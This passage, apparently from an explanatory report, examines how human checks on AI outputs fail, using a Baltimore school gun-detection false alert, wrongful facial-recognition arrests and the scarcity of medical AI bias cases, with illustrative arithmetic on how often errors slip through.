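In one case, armed police responded to a false AI alert even though human reviewers had caught the error. On 20 October 2025, student Taki Allen was sitting outside his high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that an AI system connected to the school's cameras mistook his crisp packet for a gun. Officers arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him before they found the packet.

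According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff had already reviewed the alert, confirmed there was no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise they had cancelled it and contacted the police officer assigned to the school. That officer called for support. The officers who came knew about a possible gun but did not know the alert had been cancelled.

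This failure differs from Osorio's because the reviewers had the right picture and enough time, and they reached the right answer. A study of their decisions alone would count the alert as a success. If reviewers cancelled 95% of false alerts but one cancellation in ten failed to reach everyone acting on the alert, 14.5% of false alerts would still have consequences, almost three times the 5% that the reviewers missed.

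The confrontation probably would not have happened if the principal had received the alert only after the security staff confirmed it. More training in spotting guns would have made no difference. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response to a real gun, which is presumably why the system alerted several people at once.

### Why comparable medical cases are scarce

Wrongful arrests make unusually clear case reports. Osorio could prove that he was in Nebraska, which proved that the match was wrong. A patient whose cancer was missed can rarely prove that a model caused the error, because a doctor working without one might have missed the cancer too. The patient may not even know that the hospital used a model.

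Showing that bias was the cause is even harder. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 15% in group B. Among 1,000 ill patients in group B, it misses 150, which is 50 more than it would miss at group A's rate. No one can tell from a patient's record whether they are one of those 50, so a lawyer for one of the 150 could show that the model failed, but not that its bias was to blame.

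Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in the care-management score, but a Black patient who did not get a place on the programme had no reason to suspect a mistake, and there was no arrest or court hearing to prompt a review. The scarcity of medical cases is therefore weak evidence that doctors catch biased outputs more often than police do.

### The errors and corrections that nobody reports

Case reports are also a poor guide to how often human checks fail in policing. When an operator rejects a lookalike, or a detective finds that a suspect was abroad, the innocent person usually never hears about it. Journalists and lawyers find only the checks that failed, and they miss some of those.

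Even failures can take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case did not become public until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. Some people never find out that a face search led to their arrest, and others may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, so a count of 15 is a minimum.

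Fifteen known wrongful arrests would not show how often human checks fail, because two numbers are unknown: how many searches produced a false candidate, and what share of the resulting wrongful arrests became public. If US searches had produced 100,000 false candidates and one wrongful arrest in ten became public, there would have been 150 such arrests, and human checks would have stopped 99.85% of the errors. If there had been 10,000 false candidates and one wrongful arrest in 200 became public, there would have been 3,000 such arrests, and the checks would have stopped only 70% of the errors.

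The case reports are also a poor measure of racial disparity. Most of the people in the early US cases were Black, possibly because the software or its reviewers made more mistakes about Black people. But the pattern could also reflect whom the police chose to search for, as with the London alerts. Publicity may also differ between groups, since it often depends on finding a lawyer willing to sue.

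For some arrests, nobody outside the police can tell whether there was an error. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a facial recognition search on a poor-quality photograph in a case about $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU, the software rated Willie Allen Lynch a low-confidence match, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not obtain enough evidence about the search before his trial to test it.
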